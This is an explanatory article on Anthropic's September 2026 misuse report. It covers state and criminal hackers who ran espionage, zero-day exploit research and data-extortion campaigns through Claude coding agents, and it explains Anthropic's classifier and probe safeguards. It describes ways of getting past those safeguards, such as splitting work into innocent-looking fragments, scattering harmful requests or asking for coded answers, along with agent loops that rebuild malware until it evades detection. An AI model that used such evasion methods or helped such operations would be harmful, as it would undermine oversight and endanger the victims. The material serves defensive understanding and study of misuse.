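# How Anthropic detected and disrupted cyber operations automated with Claude: the September 2026 report

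## What the September 2026 report covers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September 2026, describes how people used the company's AI models for hacking, propaganda, spying, fraud and weapons work, and how the company responded. Anthropic develops Claude, a family of large language models that can converse, write software and, with the right tools, run commands on a computer. Its Threat Intelligence team, which produced the report, investigates misuse and works with a broader Safeguards team on the company's defences. Vicens and Baptista (2026) covered the report for Reuters the day it came out, in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, and led with the biological research and a suspected Russian espionage campaign against Ukraine.

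The report, published in September 2026, covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some began earlier, including a propaganda network that registered its websites in mid-2025. The introduction refers to the past eight months and the cyber chapter to the past six, but both give the December-to-August dates, so those are the ones to use. These operations are separate from an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and described that November in the last of three earlier threat reports.

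The report covers seven kinds of harm: cyber operations, influence operations (covert efforts to sway public debate), surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons development, and illicit distillation (covertly collecting one model's answers in bulk to train another). In the PDF edition, cyber operations take up 37 pages, slightly fewer than influence operations, while scams take up four. The cyber cases, which are the subject here, involve six numbered threat actors (people or groups that carry out malicious operations), including a suspected Russian state espionage group, affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters, and a lone hacktivist (a hacker with political aims). The chapter boundaries are a little arbitrary. For example, an Iranian actor who built Windows spyware and phishing pages appears under surveillance, though the tools would have fitted just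 as well among the cyber cases.

Anthropic cautions that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity the team has found so far. They can show that something happened, but not how common it is. For instance, Anthropic writes that in a majority of the cyber operations AI did the work or coordinated it, rather than only answering questions as a chatbot would. That is a majority of a hand-picked set, and a team picking for novelty will tend to pick the autonomous operations. CyberScoop printed the caveat in its article *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. A few cases are enough to show that small actors can run such campaigns, but not how many do. The sample also includes only people whom Anthropic caught.

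A GTG (Generative Threat Group) number is Anthropic's internal label for an actor it has seen abusing AI. The label can cover one person, such as the hacktivist GTG-50029, or several loosely connected clusters, such as the ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014). In the cyber chapter, the Chinese-speaking group's number begins with 1, the Russian espionage group's with 2, and those of the criminals and the hacktivist with 5, though any rule behind this is an inference from the cases.

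Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than without it. Anthropic considers it in terms of speed, scale and depth. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody observed the same actor working without Claude. Anthropic can time an intrusion. For example, one ShinyHunters affiliate took roughly three hours to go from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems. But Anthropic has to judge how long the same person would have needed without Claude, so it describes its uplift figures as an attempt.

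### How people reach Claude

The simplest way to use Claude is through the chat assistant at claude.ai, on a free or paid plan. Software developers more often use the API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to Claude and receive answers. The program identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that belongs to an account. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* compares the key to a credit card number, because anyone who obtains it can use Claude and the owner pays. Developers often leak keys by accident, for instance in code they post on a public site such as GitHub. A leaked key gives a thief free use of Claude and helps hide the thief's identity, since the requests seem to come from the legitimate owner.

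Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, accepts a claude.ai login or an API key, and it also works through four cloud services. The services differ in who operates them, according to Anthropic's *Feature availability*. Google operates Claude on its Agent Platform, while Anthropic operates the version on Microsoft Foundry, which runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The other two services are sold through Amazon. Customers of Claude Platform on AWS buy from Amazon, but their requests go to Anthropic's API. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud division is the data processor, the party that handles customers' data, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*.

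These details matter because a company can examine only the data it handles and can later review only what it has kept. Some qualified business customers also have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their prompts and answers. This arrangement is meant to protect confidentiality, but in one of the biological cases Anthropic found a platform using it to hide what its customers were asking.

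Resellers are the remaining route. Anthropic does not offer Claude in several countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and a grey market has developed to get around the restriction. Operators open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen cards, add stolen API keys, and pass other people's requests through these accounts and keys. Anthropic calls these proxy services, also known as "transfer stations". A single account can therefore serve many users. In another of the biological cases, an account that had drafted a grant application on poxviruses turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Many legitimate companies also build products on Claude and send their customers' requests through their own accounts.

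### Coding agents and their parts

A coding agent is an AI tool that runs commands and edits files over many steps, whereas a chatbot only returns text. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads a body of code, edits files, runs commands and connects to other software that programmers use, according to Anthropic's *Overview* of the product.

The user states a goal, and the agent gathers information, takes an action, and checks the result, repeating these steps until the job is done. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again. A bigger job can take dozens of steps. The user can interrupt at any point and can choose a setting that makes the agent ask permission less often.

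Claude itself produces only text. To carry out a long task, it relies on scaffolding, which is the code, tools and saved memory around a model. (Anthropic's documentation calls the layer that Claude Code provides a "harness".) Each new session starts with no conversation history, so Claude Code loads a file of standing instructions that the user wrote and notes that the model saved earlier. Anyone with some programming skill can build scaffolding, and some of it is free to download. Anthropic names PentAGI, a public framework for running attacks with AI agents, and reports that two of the six cyber actors used frameworks of that sort.

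A subagent is an AI agent that receives part of a task from another AI agent. In Claude Code, each subagent has its own context window, the text a model can take into account at once. It normally starts without the history of the main conversation and returns only its result. Several subagents can run at the same time. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) includes a harmless example in which three subagents study an unfamiliar program in parallel. One lists the points where other software can connect to the program, one works out how its database is organised, and one traces how users log in.

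A skill is a reusable set of instructions that a user saves for a coding agent. It consists of a folder with a text file and sometimes templates and scripts. The agent loads the skill when the user calls it by name or when the task matches the skill's description. Anthropic's sample skill launches three subagents to check new code for security, speed and style, then merges their findings into one list.

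Programmers use all of these features every day. The threat actors used them too, and an appendix to the September report lists the skills they wrote. Misuse is hard to spot because the work is split into pieces. A subagent told to list the services running on a server is doing something that system administrators and security testers do constantly, and the reason for the task may be in a skill file or another agent's instructions. People can also split work by hand, with the same effect. The Iranian spyware developer broke projects into web-development requests that each looked innocent, and Anthropic concedes that its safeguards performed less consistently against these fragments than against openly malicious requests.

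### Which models the actors used

Claude models come in classes that trade capability against speed and price. Haiku is the fastest and cheapest, Sonnet is for everyday work, and Opus is for harder reasoning and long coding jobs. Above them is the Mythos class, which Anthropic's *Claude models explained* describes as one underlying model offered in two forms. Claude Mythos goes to trusted organisations that do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work, while Claude Fable has additional safeguards and is open to the public. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) at $8 for Fable 5.2, $4 for Opus 5.5, $2 for Sonnet 5.5 and as little as 10 cents for Haiku 5.5. The disrupted operations presumably ran on earlier versions; the cyber chapter gives the classes without version numbers.

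The cyber actors used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and notes that safeguards greatly reduce their usefulness for harmful cyber work. Across all seven harm areas, it reports only one case of misuse involving either model, which was distillation. This appears to be the case in which researchers at the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking ability.

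The absence means less than it first suggests, because these models were available for only part of the period. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates the strictly limited release of Mythos Preview to early April 2026. Fable 5 followed on 9 June, but Anthropic suspended it three days later after a US government directive, according to FreeAcademy's *Which Claude Model Should You Use in 2026?* (2026). Fable was back by the time of the September report, but the general public had it for at most twelve weeks of the nine-month period, far less time than attackers had with Opus.

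Zhipu's behaviour is better evidence that the safeguards had an effect. After they blocked its attempts on Fable, its staff moved to Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model. Anthropic observed that they did so expressly because they considered the safeguards there weaker. Fable's defences therefore succeeded, but they diverted a determined user to other models. Mythos does not appear in the cyber cases, though at least one criminal group sought access to an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes, and every one failed.

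### What a provider does about misuse

An AI provider sees a different part of an operation from the part that a victim or a security firm sees. It may see the planning and the toolmaking, sometimes before anything has happened to anyone. It often loses sight of what happens afterwards on other people's systems. Its job, put in order, is roughly this:

1. Notice that somebody's use looks malicious, through automated detectors, the team's own investigations or a tip from outside.
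2. Rank the actor by the danger they pose, so that the worst cases get attention first. Anthropic has studied this problem using 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.
3. Block harmful requests before an answer goes out.
4. Ban the account, along with any others that investigators can link to the same actor.
5. Prevent return, by watching for the actor's known habits and by requiring some users to verify who they are.
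6. Warn others, including governments, other AI companies and the victims, and publish technical traces that defenders can search for.

Real cases don't always follow this order. Blocking is largely automatic and can come first. In one of the biological cases, a blocked request set off the investigation. Investigators may also find new accounts long after the first ban and have to start over.

Anthropic says it "disrupted" every case, a word that refers mainly to the fourth step. In the chapter on conventional weapons, the company defines it as banning every account it could link to the actor, and says this shut down the whole operation. Bans did not shut down every operation in the report. The operator of the platform that hid its customers' biology questions was using Claude again within days of the bans, and within weeks was developing the platform again from subscriptions under new identities.

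## What the disrupted operations did with Claude

Three of the six cyber cases cover most of what attackers gained from Claude: a suspected Russian espionage campaign, a Chinese-speaking group that hunted for software flaws, and a loose collection of criminals who stole data and demanded money for it. The three had little in common apart from using Claude, and they relied on it for different amounts of their work.

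Anthropic describes those amounts as a scale of autonomy. At the low end, an actor asks Claude for help with malware or a fake login page and then carries out the attack themselves. Further along, Claude runs commands inside a victim's network while a human chooses each target. At the high end, groups of agents work on several victims in parallel, for hours or days, with minimal supervision. Anthropic also found scheduled jobs that ran with nobody involved.

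The scale works better for tasks than for actors, because one actor's tasks can fall at different points on it during an operation. Anthropic uses GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, as its example of the middle range because a person made each targeting decision. But the group also had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens and copied victims' cloud storage without any human action, which puts those jobs at the far end.

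In the September 2025 espionage campaign, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a human operator had groups of Claude Code instances carry out 80–90% of the tactical operations independently. Anthropic now reports the same way of working in every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

The cyber chapter does not disclose what first drew Anthropic's attention to the three actors below, but the way coding agents work indicates what the company could have seen. Everything a coding agent reads, every command it issues and every result it gets back passes through the model as text, so whoever runs the model handles that text. Ordinary software that Claude wrote earlier and that now runs by itself sends nothing back to whoever runs the model. The visible signs listed under each case are inferences from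 this, and Anthropic has not confirmed that it used any of them.

### GTG-20006: the espionage campaign

Anthropic calls its attribution consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group also known as APT29 and Cozy Bear, but does not name the group outright. Western intelligence agencies have attributed Midnight Blizzard to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026). One of the operators spoke Russian and used the handle JackPoterz.

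The targets were ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. Most were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with others in the Middle East, Asia and North Africa. Anthropic counts more than 20 targeted organisations, but also reports that the group scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. The first figure is therefore either a minimum or excludes organisations that the group only scanned.

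What set the operation apart was the way it maintained its malware. Spies who write their own tools have always had to replace them. A security company finds a sample and publishes a way to recognise it, and the attackers then have to change the program before they can safely use it again, which costs them time and skilled labour. GTG-20006 handed this chore to agents:

1. Monitoring agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware.
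2. If a product did, agents modified the malware and rebuilt it.
3. The agents repeated the check and the changes until nothing detected the new version.
4. The finished version went onto disposable servers, ready for use against victims.

Anthropic concludes that AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders", because a new detection no longer slows a capable attacker for long. It adds "at least in theory", which is a warranted qualification. ReversingLabs, a security company that had classified the malware weeks before Anthropic published, received five builds of a stager (a small program that prepares the way for the main malware) in 25 days. Each build had a different hash, a fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, so a defender who blocks files by hash had to add a new block for each one.

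But a human programmer could also produce one build every five days, and ReversingLabs acknowledges that it cannot tell from its data whether AI produced these. When it compared the five files by similarity, it found just two variants of the code, so a defender looking for similar code would have had a much easier time than one looking for identical files. ReversingLabs may have received only some of the builds.

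Workflows built on Claude also ran much of the phishing, or tricking people into giving up access. They researched and registered web domains, configured the hosting, sent the emails and watched for successful compromises. The main technique abused the genuine sign-in process of cloud email services. The human operator stepped in mostly to edit the Claude Code skills, the written instructions that drove these workflows.

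*Anthropic's Misuse Report, Condensed to 117 Findings* (Miessler, 2026), an AI-written digest, gives a little more detail on the skills. It describes separate agent roles for infrastructure, malware, phishing pages and iPhone software research, as well as saved records of failed exploits so that later sessions did not try them again. An AI-written digest is weak evidence, but this arrangement would be natural for anyone who uses coding agents heavily.

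People were more closely involved once the group was inside a network. Under the group's direction, Claude ran commands on victims' systems, collected credentials and moved from one compromised machine to others in the same network (lateral movement). It helped extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also automated registering the group's own devices with a victim's organisation, which helped the group keep its access.

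The group took mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone vision system. After several days of study, it knew the system's architecture, parts and suppliers, as well as details of a product the maker had not announced. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa.

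The group also targeted individuals. It took over WhatsApp accounts and exported the conversations, and its targets included at least two former high-level Ukrainian officials. It reached travellers through at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft had described before Anthropic did. It also found flaws in camera-streaming services that gave it access to live video.

Anthropic often writes "the actor" without specifying whether a person or Claude did the work. For example, Martin writes that the spies used Claude to reverse-engineer the drone system, but Anthropic's sentence mentions only the actor. Martin is probably right, because Anthropic states that the group used AI at every point in its operations.

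A provider could in principle have seen:

- skills for phishing and malware maintenance, which the agent loaded again and again across sessions;
- malware code followed by a detection result, an edit and another detection result, in a long repeating cycle;
- the output of commands on machines that belonged to ministries and manufacturers;
- the contents of other people's mailboxes, when Claude sorted the stolen data.

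Security firms that imitate attackers for clients also rewrite their tools to avoid detection, so this cycle alone would not prove that a user was an attacker. Finding a Ukrainian ministry's email in the same account would come close to proving it. Anthropic would not have directly seen the redirected hotel traffic or the infected phones, and it may not have seen the scheduled jobs either if they ran as ordinary scripts.

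### GTG-10007: the exploit researchers

Anthropic believes these Chinese-speaking operators probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. It calls their work a sustained espionage operation but names no agency that commissioned it. Two of them were undergraduates in a school of computer and communication engineering. One of the operators had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive cyber role at another, QiAnXin.

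Anthropic describes a team of unstated size that included two undergraduates, but press accounts have tended to leave out the other members. CyberScoop wrote of two undergraduates who ran the "exploit foundry", and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* says Anthropic traced the whole operation to two people. The team also had an operator with industry experience and perhaps several other members, so its work is weaker evidence of uplift than the same work by two students alone would be.

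The team simultaneously broke into systems, surveyed foreign governments' networks, took security products apart to find flaws, developed malware, and built infrastructure for gathering information. For reconnaissance and the work that follows a break-in, a lead agent divided the job among many subagents working in parallel, which Anthropic calls an "agent swarm".

The operators also saved target lists, stolen credentials, the state of each intrusion and their standing instructions. This let any session resume an attack partway through, much as a programmer's agent resumes work on an unfinished feature.

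The group's most productive work was research into zero-days, flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about. It targeted network and security appliances, which organisations use to connect and protect their systems. The workflow put an appliance's software into a decompiler, which turns a finished program back into something closer to readable code. An agent examined the code over thousands of calls to the decompiler and used a store of earlier findings to help form hypotheses about where a flaw might be. It then wrote an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and tested it on a copy of the product in the group's lab. When an exploit failed, the agent revised it and tried again. Successful exploits went into a private collection.

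One such workflow yielded more than a dozen zero-days in a month that Anthropic calls "possible"; the chapter does not give the share that turned out to be real. Anthropic is more definite that the group found multiple unknown flaws in a major security product and validated them in its own lab, and that it produced working exploits for several families of appliances.

Honest researchers do nearly all of this too. They decompile products, look for flaws, write exploits to prove the flaws are real, and then tell the maker. GTG-10007 kept its exploits and, in a separate workflow, tried to use exploits against the same kinds of appliances at government organisations in several countries. Anthropic does not report whether those attempts succeeded.

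Other workflows needed even less attention. One searched continuously for exposed systems in sectors the operators gave it. It mapped what it found, checked the entry points against known flaws, and used each round's findings to widen the next search. Thirteen agents ran on a schedule and downloaded material from websites, including public US military and government pages such as contract postings. Another process summarised and scored the material in the style of an intelligence report and sent digests to a portal.

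The group targeted roughly fifty organisations in education, retail, energy, healthcare, finance and other fields. Anthropic details three results. The group copied hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company. It got into a retailer's production systems and showed that it could alter them. It also retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

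The third result is a bit puzzling because Anthropic also writes that the group directed its hands-on efforts exclusively at victims inside China. If both statements are accurate, automated workflows must have obtained the Southeast Asian records with little human help, which would be one of the more worrying facts in the case. Anthropic does not connect the two statements, and it may be using "hands-on" loosely.

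During the hands-on intrusions, the operators worked with Claude inside the victim's network. Claude listed the machines it could reach, gathered credentials and data, sent them back, and used what it had found to move to the next machine. Outside these intrusions, the operators mostly developed the workflows and used their output.

The signs within a provider's reach included:

- thousands of decompiler calls in close succession, along with exploit code that changed after each test;
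- memory files full of targets and stolen credentials, which new sessions loaded;
- regular activity while the operators were away;
- the same tools and infrastructure in the hands of several operators;
- an exploit from a research session that turned up in another session, now aimed at a government's equipment.

The last sign is the most revealing but also the hardest to find, because someone has to connect two sessions, and the first could pass for a security company's work. Request speed is easier to measure. Anthropic described the request rates in the 2025 campaign as physically impossible for a human. But a programmer running several subagents also sends requests faster than anyone could type, so a high rate proves only that the requests are automated.

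### GTG-50014: the ShinyHunters affiliates

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates appeared to use their own tools and routines, but they shared a business model of stealing data in bulk and threatening to publish it unless the victim paid. The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) applies the GTG-50014 label to one French-speaking operator and lists another affiliate separately, whereas Anthropic's heading covers them all. The figures journalists quote most come from different break-ins, probably by different people, so they do not describe one typical attack.

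The French-speaking operator, known as frkoo among other aliases, began by collecting credentials. Ten rented Amazon servers downloaded and unpacked 1.8 million different Android apps, then used TruffleHog, an existing tool, to search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Verified credentials went straight to a Telegram group. Frkoo also collected stolen access tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub. These two sources provided the initial access for most of the breaches that Anthropic has confirmed as frkoo's.

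Most of that pipeline could have run without AI, since downloading, unpacking and scanning are routine jobs for conventional software. Anthropic does not specify which parts Claude built or operated. AI makes a clearer difference once an intruder has a working credential and is inside an unfamiliar company's systems. Anthropic compares the affiliates' method to "vibe hacking", in which the operator sets a general goal, such as getting data out of whatever a credential opens. The agent examines the environment, writes and runs scripts, reports back, and continues until it is done. Anthropic adds that very often the operator may not understand the systems under attack.

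An unusual, badly documented setup used to give a company some protection, because a thief first had to spend time learning how everything fitted together. An agent can learn this quickly and do the same at the next company, which removes that protection.

Another affiliate appeared to specialise in supply-chain theft, breaking into one company to reach its customers. It breached an online software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customer organisations. It then copied stored login sessions containing more than 2,100 sets of tokens for Azure AD, Microsoft's login system for businesses. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who steals one may be able to act as that user without a password. The sets came from more than 40 corporate tenants (each an organisation's own area within the system). The job took about 34 hours and, according to Anthropic,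 AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic does not report how many of the tokens the thieves used, so the number of further break-ins may be much smaller than the number of tokens stolen.

In a separate compromise, an attacker got into another software provider through a flaw in its website and took data from thousands of customer organisations. Claude helped identify and understand the provider's programming interfaces, create tokens with higher privileges, and build tools for exporting data in bulk. Anthropic's wording suggests that Claude's help was more ordinary here than in the token theft.

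The affiliates also stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records. They posted the data on a public website to pressure the company into paying a ransom. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes, though Anthropic reports this only as their claim.

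For a provider, the visible signs could have been:

- credentials for many unrelated organisations in one account, with attempts to find out which ones worked;
- broad instructions to get data from a system, followed by long runs of scripts that the user barely commented on;
- scripts that copied entire databases, or the records of every customer of a software company;
- an attack that suddenly continued on a different API key, since some affiliates switched to keys stolen from their victims.

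An IT contractor also handles many clients' credentials and might export a whole database for a migration. But the contractor's clients would not have left their passwords inside an Android app. The provider would have seen little of the app downloads if ordinary scripts did them, and it probably would have seen none of the sales on Telegram.

### How long the breaches took

Anthropic says in summary that these operations completed breaches in two to three hours, a range The Next Web repeats. The case studies describe one intrusion that took roughly three hours and another that took unspecified "hours", but none gives a two-hour figure. For comparison, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) covers a separate criminal who also used a multi-agent framework.

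| Operation | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ShinyHunters affiliate, cloud intrusion | From one stolen developer token to full administrative control | Roughly 3 hours |
| ShinyHunters affiliate, enterprise software company | From first access to bulk data theft | "Only hours" |
| ShinyHunters affiliate, session store | Copying more than 2,100 token sets | About 34 hours |
| Separate criminal in The Hacker News | Compromising thousands of third-party credentials | Under 6 hours |

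These times measure different things, so the rows should not be ranked against each other. The three-hour figure counts from when the intruders already had a working token. It leaves out the search for the token, which may have taken weeks, and everything after the takeover, when the intruders went through the company's data stores one by one. There are also no times for the intrusions that stalled, so the typical attempt could be much slower.

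Still, three hours is short compared with how organisations usually work. A human reviewer who looked at a suspicious account the next morning would have been too late to prevent the cloud takeover, so operations that fast have to be stopped automatically. The same reviewer might have interrupted the 34-hour token theft partway through, and would have had plenty of time to investigate GTG-10007, whose research went on for at least a month.

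### What people kept for themselves

One of Anthropic's two caveats about its scale of autonomy is that humans still made the decisions that mattered most to them, including which targets to choose, whether the results were good and how to make money from them. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes humans as often supervising the work rather than doing it by hand.

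The operations varied a lot in how much of the targeting was left to humans. The Russian group's operator picked individual targets. GTG-10007's operators picked sectors, and the search workflow then expanded its own list. The ShinyHunters affiliates largely took whatever their scans turned up, so their targets depended partly on who had been careless with passwords. Humans chose the targets in all three operations, but that could mean naming a particular ministry or just looking through a list of working credentials.

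People kept more control over making money, deciding whom to extort and how to apply pressure. frkoo ran a shop for stolen payment cards at a web address that imitated the French national police. The attacker who reached thousands of organisations through one software provider also claimed to have collected bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to people who report security flaws. The payments were $2,000 and $5,000, from two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted.

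Autonomy is also separate from severity. More autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but the damage depends on what the attackers reach and what they do with it. Anthropic writes that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a human directed every step. It does not list them, but some of the cases it describes support the point. The thirteen scheduled agents of GTG-10007 had no human in the loop, and they mostly gathered material that anyone could read. Of the two supply-chain thefts, agents did nearly all the work in the one that affected about 200 customer organisations, while Claude seems to have played a more limited part in the one that affected thousands.

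This is in slight tension with Anthropic's *attack navigator*, an analysis of the 832 banned accounts, which found that orchestration now separates high-risk from low-risk actors better than technical skill does. They can both be true, because people who coordinate agents may well be more dangerous on average even though a patient spy can do grave harm one command at a time.

Autonomy also changes which victims are worth attacking. A small company's data could earn an attacker about as much as before, but if an agent can do most of the work, each attempt takes less skill and labour. Anthropic expects more attacks on targets that used to be too marginal to bother with. A provider would then see many small intrusions alongside the few grave ones. A detector tuned only to unattended agents could flag the thirteen collectors of public web pages but miss the person who was directing Claude through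 a ministry's network.

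## How suspicious use is noticed: classifiers, probes and account signals

Anthropic does not disclose which signal exposed any of the six cyber operations. It is more open elsewhere in the September report. In the chapter on influence operations, for example, it says a tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates Russia's Wagner Group, led it to a Russian-run propaganda effort at a radio station in the Central African Republic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the analysis of 832 banned accounts, comes closest to this for hacking. Automated safeguards and human investigators together found those accounts, but the analysis does not give the number each found.

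Anthropic has a good reason to keep quiet, since attackers could try to avoid any signal it published. But outsiders can't tell whether a detector caught the Russian spies or somebody tipped the company off. Anthropic's research papers, support pages and system cards (the long test reports it publishes with each new model) describe its detectors but don't tie any of them to a particular cyber case.

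### How a classifier scores text

A classifier is a separate model that scores a request or an answer for signs of a forbidden use. Anthropic's current ones descend from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), and building one goes roughly like this:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what Claude may and may not help with.
2. They use the rules to generate a large number of artificial exchanges, some harmless and some not.
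3. They train a model on these examples until it can score text it has never seen.
4. They choose a threshold, and any text that scores above it counts as a flag.

In Anthropic's example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, a class that includes nerve agents. Because the training examples are artificial, staff can respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating more examples, without waiting for enough real attacks.

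A low threshold catches more attackers but also flags more innocent people. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately left a wide "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid a flag.

The first version used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Together they cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

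Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or get an answer in coded language that meant little to anyone who hadn't seen the question. But attackers who used these disguises got worse answers from the model. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 dropped from 74.2% correct to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with another.

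Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores each part of the answer together with the request that led to it. Hired testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. That is about half the rate, though two is a small number to base a rate on. The new classifier took about 50% more compute to run.

An exchange classifier helps when the pieces of a disguised request are in one conversation, but it is much less effective against someone who splits a project into separate requests, as the Iranian spyware developer did.

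### How a probe reads internal activity

A probe is much smaller than a classifier and doesn't process text at all. As a language model works through text, each of its layers turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies every one of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

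p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training finds weights that give high probabilities for harmful exchanges and low probabilities for harmless ones.

The probe adds almost no computation because it reads activations that the guarded model has to compute anyway. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma models, a probe on all the layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

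Training a probe to work while an answer is still being generated is somewhat tricky, because the training labels cover whole exchanges and many harmful exchanges begin innocently. A simple training method would penalise the probe for rating those innocent openings as harmless. The researchers instead gave most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm, which avoids that problem and heavily penalises confident false alarms. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so one odd word would not set off an alarm. Both changes suit coding agents, whose sessions often start with routine steps such as listing files.

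The best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks in a set of roughly 7,000 exchanges, almost matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the classifiers did. Using a probe also requires access to the model's internals, which customers and outside security firms don't have. The researchers cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens for this comparison, and a long coding session can run well beyond that.

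### Passing cases from a cheap check to a costly one

A provider can save money by running a cheap check on everything and a costly one only on what the cheap check flags. The cheap check can then be set to flag fairly readily, because a flag leads to the second check rather than a refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues first tried this with two classifiers, one about a third the size of the other. The small one processed all traffic and passed about 10% to the large one. If the large one uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the pair uses about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. Replacing the small classifier with a probe that needs almost no compute therefore greatly reduced the total.

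In the final system, a probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The system then decides using a weighted average of the probe's raw score, before the squeezing function (55%), and the classifier's score (45%). Anthropic ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 to January 2026 in a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic.

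| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving is large, but the improvement in refusals depends on which system is the baseline. The researchers compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the original 2025 system's 0.38%. Their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and two of their intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

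All of these tests used questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Malicious hacking is probably harder to distinguish from honest work, because far more people have a legitimate reason to write an exploit than to make a nerve agent.

### The version for hacking

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes a cyber safeguard with the same two stages. A probe screens all traffic and passes on anything it flags as related to cybersecurity. The system then combines a classifier's output with the probe's to decide whether to block the conversation. As described, the probe selects by subject, so it would pass on conversations from a hospital's security team as well as from criminals.

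For training data, Anthropic collected real examples of forbidden cyber use, adapted them to resemble the jailbreaks it worries about most, and added attacks that its automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because it considers them the route to widespread abuse. Anthropic does not report how much traffic the cyber probe passes on.

It does report coverage, the share of harmful test examples that the system flags. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test, meaning they flag practically all of its harmful examples. That's encouraging, but Anthropic ran the test on its own model, and real attackers can look different from the examples.

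In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model's classifier coverage is close to Fable 5's and far above that of earlier models outside the Fable line. The card came out in the eighth of the nine months that the cyber cases span, so for most of that period the attackers in the disrupted operations were probably using models whose classifiers missed considerably more.

Coverage also depends on what Anthropic designs a classifier to detect. The classifiers on Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 flag attempts to find flaws in compiled programs without the source code, because attackers do this more often than defenders. GTG-10007's research on security appliances fits that description well. But the cyber classifiers for Fable 5 do not cover web scraping or getting past anti-bot checks, and the group's thirteen scheduled agents did both when collecting material from websites. Separate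 classifiers block some out-of-scope activities, but Anthropic does not specify which.

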